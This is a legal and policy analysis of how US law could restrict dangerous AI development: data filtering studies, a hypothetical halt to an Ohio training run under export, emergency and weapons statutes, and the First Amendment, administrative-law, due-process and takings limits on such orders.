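Two 2026 follow-ups suggest that filtering works better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For their largest models, filtering had the same effect as cutting the computing power used to learn medicine by a factor of 7,000.

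*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examines specialised models that learn from protein sequences. These are closer to the biological tools that worry officials, and developers usually publish their weights. The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins largely intact. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for other proteins.

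Fine-tuning on the missing data restored almost all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. The results come from one training run per model, and a single family of viruses accounted for most of the loss. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well the models predict proteins but did not measure how much they would help an attacker.

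Their estimate leaves out the cost of finding the data, because most of the relevant viral sequences are already public. Filtering and legal controls on data therefore depend on each other. Filtering an open-weight model's training data achieves little if anyone can download what the developer left out. Legal limits on new data are also of little use if a model can infer that data from what is already available. The protein experiment is fairly encouraging about this second risk, since the models needed examples from a virus family to become good at predicting it. Rules for data that laboratories have yet to produce could therefore make a difference, but the government can currently impose them only on research it funds.

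## Stopping a training run

A developer that has its data can start training without anyone's permission. Most of the available statutes do not apply when an American company trains a model on American chips in the United States, because the company is not exporting, publishing or selling anything.

### A run that is 40 per cent complete

Suppose an American developer is training a model on 100,000 chips in an Ohio data centre, which it rents from an American cloud company. The run should take 90 days, and 36 have passed. A fifth of the engineers are foreign nationals. Tests of a saved copy suggest that the finished model will be unusually good at designing pathogens. Officials hear about the results and want to stop the run while they work out how serious the danger is.

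| Law | What officials could obtain | How fast | How the company could lawfully continue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic Energy Act | Nothing for a biological danger; an injunction if the model also revealed nuclear secrets | Days | Finish the run and keep the secrets to itself |
| Export Control Reform Act | A letter requiring a licence before foreign engineers receive the weights or other controlled technology | Hours | Train with its American staff |
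| Defense Production Act | A priority order that displaces the run from some chips, or a demand for information | Days | Move to other chips; answer the questions and carry on |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A ban on dealings with certain foreigners | Days, under an existing emergency | Drop those customers or investors |
| Supply-chain laws | Exclusion from government contracts | About a week in Anthropic's case | Give up the government business |
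| Federal Trade Commission Act | A lawsuit over unfair or deceptive practices | Months | Train while the case proceeds |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Closure of the data centre, on a very strained reading | Hours after a proclamation | Persuade a court that AI chips aren't navigational aids |
| Biological weapons statute | An injunction, if a judge accepts a new theory | Days or weeks | Show that it isn't knowingly helping anyone make a weapon |

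The export letter would probably disrupt the run most. Anthropic cut off all its customers in June 2026 because it couldn't tell which were foreign, but an employer knows its own staff's nationalities. Foreign engineers who are lawful permanent residents could stay on the run, and the employer could move the others to different work the same afternoon. If those others included the people who keep the cluster working, the run might stall for a while. BIS could refuse their licences indefinitely, but it still couldn't stop the remaining four-fifths of the team from working.

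Officials could also use several of these powers at once. A company facing an export letter, a priority order and the threat of a supply-chain designation might decide that pausing the run would hurt it less than fighting the government. The pause would be voluntary, and the company could resume training when the pressure eased.

The government would need statutory authority to directly order a developer to stop a training run. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine a system in which developers would need government approval at several stages, including before training, and conclude that Congress would have to create it. They also say that "the Emergency Powers Act" may let the government restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency, but no federal statute has that name. If they mean the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, they are too optimistic about applying it to a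 run like this one, because no foreigner has an interest in it.

### Chip licences and data centres abroad

Chip licences can prevent a run from starting, but they have little effect on one already under way. They apply to exports, so the chips in Ohio never needed one. BIS has changed its export policy repeatedly. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how it treats licence applications. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that in March the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports worldwide.

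The control that comes closest to regulating training itself took effect on November 19, 2026. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which gave them the computing power without the exports. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert on the law firm Wiley's website, explains that BIS's old position on cloud computing had left this legal. According to a BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.)

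Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule regulates the chips, which avoids the question of whether remote access is an export. BIS decides applications case by case. It says it aims to undermine these companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips.

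The rule can also apply after the chips have arrived. If a data centre in Malaysia buys them for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese laboratory, the change of use needs a licence. Data centres can't stay below the threshold just by dividing the work between sites. The law firm briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that BIS adds together "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources and balance workloads.

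"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed that accounts for arithmetic precision. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. At 40% of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which President Biden's order required developers to report a run. The threshold therefore covers projects far smaller than a leading laboratory's largest runs. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

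However, the rule doesn't stop a training run immediately. Data centres that were already supplying these companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. If a Chinese company was 40% of the way through a 90-day run in Malaysia when the rule took effect, the run would finish on about January 12, five weeks before the deadline. After the deadline, BIS says that a data centre without a licence will "face future export restrictions". That should worry an operator that wants to keep buying American chips, but may not worry one that already has enough.

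The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

In the same rule, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, ending doubt about whether it was still part of the regulations, and removed entry 4E091, which controlled model weights. Officials who wanted to keep the Ohio developer's weights in the country could no longer rely on that entry and would have to write to the company individually or create a new control.

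### Customers of American cloud companies

The November rule doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Ohio, because those chips haven't left the United States. On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a different rule for American cloud companies. It would mainly have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify their foreign customers' identities, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). The Commerce Secretary could also have prohibited or set conditions on access for customers from certain foreign jurisdictions.

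Providers would have had to report a foreign customer's training run if they knew it could produce a large model useful for malicious hacking. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that "knowledge" included being aware of a high probability that this was the case, so a provider couldn't avoid reporting by deliberately not asking.

Commerce appears never to have adopted this rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy of the text. The proposal implemented Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, and an order President Trump signed on the last full day of his first term. Commerce could therefore probably revive at least the identity checks.

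The rule would not have covered the Ohio run even if it had been in force, because the developer is American. It relied on emergency economic powers, which apply only when a foreign party is involved. Extending the same checks to American customers would require another legal basis.

### Pressure on suppliers

Officials who can't order the developer to stop might turn to the companies it depends on. The chip maker has the least influence in the short term. It could refuse to deliver more chips or replace broken ones, but the 100,000 chips already in Ohio would keep working.

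The cloud company hosting a training run could end it within minutes by cutting off the developer's access. No statute clearly lets the government order this on safety grounds, although an allocation order under the Defense Production Act might be worth trying. The company could suspend the run voluntarily if its contract with the developer allows it. If the contract doesn't, the developer could sue for its losses, and the company would have a weak defence if it had acted only on an official's phone call.

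The government has much more power over a supplier with ties to a foreign adversary. In its *Notice of Final Determination* (2026), published on December 1, BIS used Executive Order 13873 to order the network company RETN to stop serving Americans. The order covers internet connections, cloud-based computing and links between data centres. RETN had to tell its American customers by the next day, and it must end the services and remove its equipment by January 1, 2027. If the Ohio data centre depended on RETN, the developer would have a month to find another network. The order doesn't help officials if the developer's suppliers are all American-owned.

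Cutting off electricity is an even less promising way to stop a training run. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department give emergency orders about generating and delivering electricity. But Congress wrote it for shortages, and cutting off one customer because of what its computers are calculating would be a very different use. Utilities also generally have a legal duty to serve customers who pay, and cutting the power wouldn't erase saved copies of the model.

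### Criminal laws on weapons

Federal laws on weapons of mass destruction apply inside the country and don't require a sale or an export. The biological weapons statute, 18 U.S.C. 175, has a ban on assistance that covers only knowing help to foreign states and organisations. The chemical weapons statute, 18 U.S.C. 229, makes it illegal to "assist or induce, in any way, any person" to develop or use a chemical weapon. Bullock and colleagues point out that the government can also seek an injunction under either law before an attack happens. For chemical weapons, the injunction can cover "preparation" for the offence.

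Bullock and colleagues suggest that the government could argue that releasing a dangerous model counts as knowing assistance. For chemical weapons, it could perhaps argue that even creating the model counts as preparation. They know of no precedent for such a lawsuit. Existing cases mostly concern people who had, or supposedly had, a dangerous substance or a device for spreading it.

The main obstacle to a weapons charge is the developer's state of mind. Halfway through a run, nobody outside the company can use the model, so the developer hasn't helped anyone. It knows at most that some future customer might misuse the finished product. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that social media companies did not knowingly give substantial assistance to an Islamic State attack just by knowing that the group used their services. That was a civil case under a different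 statute, but a court is very unlikely to require less for a criminal weapons conviction.

Officials couldn't easily fix this problem by sending a warning, as they might under the Atomic Energy Act's "reason to believe" test. A letter telling the Ohio company that its model can design pathogens would prove that the company knew about the ability, but not that it knew of anyone who planned to use it.

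The Supreme Court has also read the chemical weapons statute narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), it refused to apply the law to a woman who had spread irritating chemicals on a rival's car door, mailbox and doorknob, although the statute's wording seemed to cover her conduct. The justices were worried about federal intrusion into ordinary local crime, which is a different concern from those AI raises. But the case makes it harder for the government to win on the words "in any way" alone.

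Another statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), comes closer to covering what a chatbot does. It punishes teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information about how to make one. The defendant must either intend the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or know that the recipient plans to use it that way. This could apply to a company whose staff read a user's plan for an attack and let the model keep helping. It doesn't apply to training a model, because a model still in training has no users.

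These laws would therefore fit a developer that trained a model to order for a terrorist group's weapons programme, but not the Ohio company.

### Learning about the danger in time

The officials in this example could easily have never heard about the tests, because no general federal rule has required developers to report training runs since January 2025. Officials who already suspect a problem can demand information under the Defense Production Act while that power lasts. Otherwise, they depend on the company, its employees or intelligence agencies to tell them.

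*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) assesses what governments would need to stop AI development. Its three authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. The paper grades each measure's technological readiness as "high" if there is no technological hurdle, "medium" if significant work remains, and "low" if there isn't even a functional prototype. Mandatory reporting, government testing and channels for whistleblowers all get a "high" grade. The grades don't cover legal authority, which American officials lack.

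Employees might speak up more readily if the government paid them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The scheme would need to be adapted for legal training runs, which produce no penalties to share.

Officials would need evidence of danger that could persuade a judge. They could test a saved copy of the model, but a copy made 40% of the way through hasn't had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, so it may perform much worse than the final version. The company would argue that the result only predicts what the finished model could do. It might also argue that it could remove the dangerous ability before release.

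Barnett and colleagues rate limits on the amount of computation as ready to use, but give only a "medium" to defining the abilities that should trigger a halt. Officials can count operations fairly easily, but while the count shows them that a run is large, they can learn very little from it about whether that particular model could help someone make a pathogen.

### Checking that the run has stopped

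If the company agrees to stop, or a court orders it to, verifying that it has stopped is relatively easy at one known data centre. Barnett and colleagues give a "high" grade to periodic inspections, continuous monitoring and data-centre-level controls. They also consider shutting down an AI system technically straightforward if it is confined to data centres. Inspectors in Ohio could count the chips and watch the electricity meter, since 100,000 idle chips use far less power than busy ones.

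The company would probably want to keep using the chips to serve customers, which would make checking harder. The meter would show that the chips were busy but might not show what they were doing. Inspectors could try to recognise training from outside measurements, or limit the speed of the connections between chips, because large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data quickly. Monitoring software could inspect the code directly, but Barnett and colleagues warn that it may be easier to subvert. They give a "low" grade to both this software and special hardware that would let a chip report or restrict its own use.

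The saved copy is also a problem because an engineer could take it to another cluster and resume training. The remaining 60% of the run would require 5.4 million chip-days, or about 18 months on 10,000 similar chips, and a secret cluster of that size would be difficult to hide from a determined investigator. But someone who wanted only the dangerous ability might not need to finish the run. They might instead train the saved copy on a small amount of specialised data, which takes far less computing power. An order that forbade only the original run would leave this option open. Barnett and colleagues therefore treat a model's initial training, later refinement and use as separate things to restrict.

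Scher lists 28 ways to check that a company has stopped doing forbidden research. They are meant for an international agreement, but many would also work within one country. AI systems could review a company's code and report only apparent violations, which would protect its trade secrets. Employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was under way. The government could also station inspectors at the company, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Several of these methods are intrusive, and Scher acknowledges that some may prove undesirable.

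Most of this would not affect small experiments. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had created about half of those methods with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Researchers would still need a big cluster to confirm their ideas, because many that work in small experiments fail in large ones. But while the Ohio chips stood idle, the company's staff could keep improving their methods on a few machines and, when the run resumed, apply what they had learned.

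## Limits set by the Constitution and administrative law

A company that receives any of these orders can ask a court to cancel it. The company can argue that the order restricts speech, that no statute authorises it, that officials gave no proper reasons or hearing, or that the government must pay for what it has taken. Courts do not appear to have decided any of these arguments in a case about an AI model, except in the two rulings on Anthropic's exclusion from government contracts. Lawyers therefore reason mostly from older cases about software, newspapers and power stations.

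### What courts have held about code

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Developers who rely on it usually start with the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley who wrote an encryption program. In the 1990s, the State Department told him he needed an export licence to publish the source code and the paper describing it. After the Commerce Department took over the rules, Judge Marilyn Patel of the U.S. District Court in San Francisco held them unconstitutional, partly because they treated encryption software differently from other software.

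In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. But the court withdrew the opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, and the dispute ended before they ruled. The opinion is therefore not binding, though other courts still cite it.

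Two later decisions do bind courts in their regions. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that judges must consider what the code does, and it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid. The ruling covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit (New York, Connecticut and Vermont) upheld an order forbidding a website to post a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court agreed that the program was partly speech, but applied "intermediate scrutiny" because the order targeted what the program did. Under this test, the government must show that a restriction serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

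Governments have usually won later cases about software. In 2008 a federal judge in Arizona refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting simulation software for a nuclear plant. In 2015 a judge in Texas declined to block export rules on files for 3D-printed guns. Mark and Scher find that courts disagree about whether software is speech but generally accept that the government may regulate what software does.

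### Training code, weights, outputs and research

Training code has a good claim to First Amendment protection because engineers write, read and discuss it, but that protection mainly helps a company that wants to publish its code. An order to halt a training run stops a computation but still lets the company publish the code. The company might reply that the run is how it produces speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on newspapers' ink and paper, so the government can't always avoid the First Amendment by regulating the equipment used to produce speech. But a halt ordered because a model can design pathogens has a much better justification than a tax that fell mainly on a few large newspapers.

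Scholars disagree most about model weights. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights are essentially instructions to a machine. Rozenshtein reasons that people don't use them to exchange ideas, and that even an expert who opens the file sees only billions of numbers. He borrows law professor Orin Kerr's point that a padlock isn't speech, even though giving someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also treats releasing weights as conduct.

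Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, takes the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He describes a language model's weights as data representing a huge body of human expression, which people have selected and arranged. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. He doesn't think it matters that people can't read the weights, because they can't read the marks on a compact disc either.

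Paradis relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that curating other people's posts, even with algorithms, can be a form of expression by a social media company. He concludes that laws aimed at the size, development or release of language models must pass "strict scrutiny". The government would then have to prove that the restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, which it rarely manages to do.

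Paradis is right about the compact disc. The judges in *Corley* similarly said that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel. But a disc reproduces a song that somebody chose, while a model can write an essay on either side of almost any question. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company is still making an expressive choice if it leaves the decision to an AI tool. Paradis also limits his argument to language models. He assumes that a protein-folding model gets only the protection given to scientific data, so his argument is less useful to developers of specialised biological models.

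Even if weights are partly speech, a court could follow *Corley* and uphold a restriction aimed at what the weights do. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which Rozenshtein wrote with the law professors Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, compares such a restriction to a ban on outdoor fires during a drought. The ban is lawful even though protesters can't burn effigies while it lasts.

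Rozenshtein concedes that people may have a right to use a model, just as the government couldn't ban a video game by calling it machine code. He thinks using a model rarely requires access to its weights, since most people use hosted models. But hosted models don't meet the needs of a researcher who has to examine the weights, or of someone who wants to keep their questions private.

Whether the First Amendment protects AI outputs depends partly on the rights of the people who read them. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) bases protection on Americans' right to receive information and on developers' editorial choices about training data and guardrails. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people send a written request before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Readers can therefore have rights even if the author has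 none. Salib replies that an AI's answer communicates nobody's thoughts, though he would give models the weaker protection that the law gives to tools for speech, such as loudspeakers. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect outputs as the user's speech.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech. The Eighth Circuit is reviewing a Minnesota law on "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images. The law imposes liability without proof of fault, and Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, thinks the decision may settle what state of mind makes an AI company liable.

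The government could restrict the most dangerous AI outputs even if the First Amendment protects outputs in general. Paradis notes that courts have let governments punish people for distributing instructions on contract killing and making illegal drugs. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit refused to protect software that generated buy and sell signals for currency futures, because customers were supposed to follow the signals automatically. If an AI agent writes an attack program and runs it without anyone reading it, the program is more like those signals than like an essay.

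Research papers have the strongest protection. Mark and Scher suggest that courts might protect a company's research less than a university's. That seems doubtful, because courts apply the weaker commercial-speech standard mainly to advertising, and a paper on training methods is not advertising.

### Orders before publication

The Supreme Court is especially suspicious of prior restraints. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), it struck down a state law that let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper, and said that preventing such restraints was the main purpose of press freedom. It also left open the narrow wartime exception that Judge Warren later relied on in the *Progressive* case.

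In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Court ruled 6–3 that the government had not justified stopping the newspapers from publishing. Lawyers often quote a test from the case that allows a court to block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher attribute the test to the Court, but it comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart that only one other justice joined. In its unsigned opinion, the Court said only that the government bears a heavy burden. Stewart's test is still the best guide to how heavy that burden is. The injunction against *The Progressive* is a rare case in which a judge found that the government had met the test.

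A secrecy order on AI research would have to meet this test. A paper on a more efficient training method doesn't cause immediate harm, because someone must first use the method to train a model and then misuse it. The government would have a better chance of blocking a paper that included a working attack on the electricity grid.

The Court is more tolerant of licensing schemes that require quick decisions and give applicants access to the courts. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it overturned a cinema operator's conviction for showing a film without submitting it to state censors, because the scheme lacked three safeguards. The censor must either approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time; any restraint before the court rules must be brief; and the censor must prove that the film is unprotected. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse a licence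 just because they dislike the applicant. A permit scheme that applies regardless of what people say, such as one for large gatherings in parks, needs adequate standards but not the full *Freedman* procedure.

Export law would have trouble meeting the requirements of *Freedman*, because a BIS letter takes effect before any judge sees it and leaves the company to sue. Rozenshtein calls the June 2026 order against Claude "standardless". The administration's newer review scheme may have a similar problem, since officials had still not published its framework when Conner wrote about it in October 2026 (*The Many Open Questions*). If weights are speech, a BIS letter forbidding their publication would probably be unconstitutional for these reasons alone, however dangerous the model.

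It is unclear whether model weights are speech, so a law requiring a license to release them might violate the First Amendment. The easiest way around this problem is to write First Amendment safeguards into the law, as *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, October 2026) proposed. Following *Freedman v. Maryland*, Congress could give officials 30 days to test a model and then require them to approve it or ask a judge to stop its release. These safeguards would burden the government little if courts decided that weights weren't speech, and could save the licensing scheme if courts decided that they were.

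The table shows how a court would probably treat three kinds of order.

| Order | Likely test | What the government must show | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on publishing weights | Intermediate scrutiny; the Pentagon Papers test if weights count fully as speech, or *Freedman* if the developer can apply for a licence | That the weights give users a dangerous ability and the ban doesn't burden much more speech than necessary | Government wins with good evidence, unless weights count fully as speech |
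| Cut-off of a hosted model | Intermediate scrutiny; strict scrutiny if officials object to the ideas in its answers | A real danger and a reasonably close fit between the danger and the order | Uncertain, especially if a better filter would remove the danger |
| Secrecy order on research | The Pentagon Papers test | That publication will almost certainly cause direct and immediate harm | Government loses in most cases |

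The outcome for a cut-off order is the hardest to predict because the government can describe the same order in two ways. If it says it is restricting an ability to break into computers, the order resembles the one in *Corley*. If it objects to answers on a particular subject, the order is content-based, and courts normally apply strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think a ban on instructions for bioweapons could survive even strict scrutiny. They contrast such a ban with the behavior of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that avoids questions about the Tiananmen Square protests.

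An order limited to foreigners abroad is easier to defend, because in 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating overseas have no First Amendment rights. But American users also lost access in June 2026, and an American company has its own right to speak to foreigners, if answering their prompts counts as speech.

Even a reporting requirement can raise a speech issue, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California as an early test of state laws that force AI companies to disclose information. A confidential report to a federal agency should be easier to defend than a required public statement, since it doesn't make the company tell its customers anything.

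### Whether Congress authorised the order

Judges often avoid constitutional questions if they can decide a case on the wording of a statute. For AI, this usually means starting with the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered an Environmental Protection Agency plan to shift the country's electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The agency relied on its authority to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Court held that such a consequential programme needed "clear congressional authorization", which this phrase didn't provide.

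Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that the major questions doctrine would apply to a system for approving AI models. Private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and no agency has specific authority over what models can do. An order against one model has smaller consequences, but a judge would probably also consider what else the same reading of the statute would allow officials to do. If the Bureau of Industry and Security can require a licence for every foreign use of Claude, it can do the same for every other American model.

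The government will answer that the major questions doctrine doesn't apply to national security. The U.S. Supreme Court's tariff ruling, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), leaves this open. Chief Justice Roberts rejected an exception for foreign affairs in a part of the opinion that only three justices supported. But he tied his reasoning to tariffs, which the Constitution empowers only Congress to impose, and expressly set aside "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in a dissent joined by two others that courts "do not employ the major questions doctrine" in foreign affairs cases at all, according to E&E News' *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*. The remaining three justices found the doctrine unnecessary to decide the case.

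No majority has decided whether the doctrine applies to an export order against a model. The foreign affairs argument would be much weaker if the government ordered an American company to halt a training run in Ohio on the ground that its American customers might misuse the model.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) also helps developers. For 40 years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's view if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent. BIS would struggle to show consistency if it argued that using a hosted model is an export, because its advisory opinions on cloud computing suggest otherwise.

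But *Loper Bright* interprets the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act and how courts review them. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most export control decisions from that law's provisions on rulemaking and court review. A company can still claim that BIS acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers, but the test is very demanding. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), as summarised by Justia, a Chinese textile company challenged BIS's decision to restrict American exports to it over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the company, holding that it had to show that the agency plainly broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute.

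The Supreme Court has since compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. American companies face the same difficulty. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), the delivery company argued that the export rules exceeded BIS's powers and denied it due process, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case.

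The argument that officials lacked authority is therefore weakest against export controls, the power they have used to shut down a model. A developer would have a better chance if it disobeyed and raised the argument as a defence to prosecution, since a judge would then have to decide what the law forbids. Few companies would do this, because their executives could go to prison.

### Reasons and public comment

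The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to consider the relevant evidence and give a reason for its decision that fits that evidence. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because officials had not properly explained the repeal. If officials ordered one developer to withdraw a model but left equally capable models alone, they would have to explain why they treated the developers differently.

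New rules also normally need public comment. Mark and Scher estimate that the process could take seven or eight months for a significant rule: 90 days for White House review of the proposal, 30 to 60 for comments, and 90 more for review of the final rule. That doesn't include the time needed to draft the rule and answer the comments, and a developer might have released a newer model by then.

The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules that involve a "military or foreign affairs function" from the comment process, and an agency can skip comments for "good cause" in an emergency. Courts interpret good cause narrowly. In 2004, however, the D.C. Circuit accepted it for a rule that let officials revoke the licences of pilots they considered security threats, even though the agencies had issued the rule more than a year after the September 11 attacks. An agency that uses either exception must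 still give reasons for its rule.

In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that controlling the movement of goods, services, data and technology across the border is a foreign affairs function, a category exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act's rulemaking requirements. Lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) said that courts would decide how far the exemption extends. The declaration makes little difference to BIS, which has its own exemption. It might matter more if another agency tried to regulate foreign access to American models.

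### Notice and a hearing

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from depriving anyone of property "without due process of law". This protection applies even though export law is exempt from ordinary court review. The most useful precedent is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace the Navy used, and President Obama ordered it on national-security grounds to sell them. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that they could still review how he had reached it. The court found that Ralls should have received notice of the planned decision, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to respond.

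An AI developer could make a similar claim, because it owns its weights and has paid to produce them. Anthropic, for example, could have pointed to the short deadline and the lack of written evidence in June 2026. The government would reply that it had to act before a dangerous bypass spread. In a real emergency, courts let officials act before holding a hearing if they provide one soon afterwards. The two courts hearing Anthropic's supply-chain cases disagreed about whether those cases involved such an emergency.

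A developer that wins a due process claim may not gain much. Ralls was not entitled to see classified evidence, which may matter most in a dispute over a dangerous model. The government can also hold a proper hearing and reissue the order. Still, a hearing in June could have let Anthropic argue that the bypass was minor before it had to shut the models down.

### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. A company that proves a taking normally gets money rather than an injunction, so a takings claim is unlikely to get a model back online.

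If officials made a developer hand over a copy of its weights for government use, the developer would have a good claim to compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and weights that a developer keeps private are valuable largely because competitors don't have them. The developer would have a weaker claim if officials only ordered it to stop using the weights. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines so that miners and equipment could move to more urgent work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court held that the government owed the owners nothing because it had not taken over the mines. An order to halt a training run looks very similar to the order that closed the mines.

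The government doesn't always have to pay for property it destroys. As Japanese troops approached Manila in 1941, the US Army destroyed oil depots there to keep them from the enemy, and the Supreme Court later denied the owners compensation for them. The government could cite that case if it deleted model weights that foreign hackers were about to steal. The case would be much less convincing support for a peacetime order to delete weights because of something the model might do years later.

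### How far judges defer

Judges tend to defer to the government's predictions about national security because they can't easily check them. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution. It accepted the government's view that even this help could free up resources for violence, without requiring proof that an attack was near. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could support restrictions on open-weight models. But the case concerned help given directly to those groups, and the Court stressed that people could still speak independently of them. A developer that publishes weights for everyone isn't working with any such group.

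In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law banning TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the law affected speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and gave substantial weight to predictions about how China might use Americans' data. The ruling is probably the most helpful precedent for the government, especially if Congress passes a law on dangerous models, because an agency acting alone under an old export statute can't claim that Congress examined the danger and chose the remedy.

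Deference also has less effect on questions of law. A judge who fully believes a secret briefing on a model's hacking abilities must still decide whether the statute covers the model. Judges can also reject a factual claim that the record contradicts, as Judge Lin did in ruling for Anthropic.

The table ranks the objections by how likely each seems to succeed.

| Objection | Chance of success | What the company gets if it wins |
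| --- | --- | --- |
| A secrecy order on research is a prior restraint | High, outside nuclear weapons | It can publish the paper |
| No statute authorises general licensing or a halt to a domestic training run | High | It can continue unless Congress changes the law |
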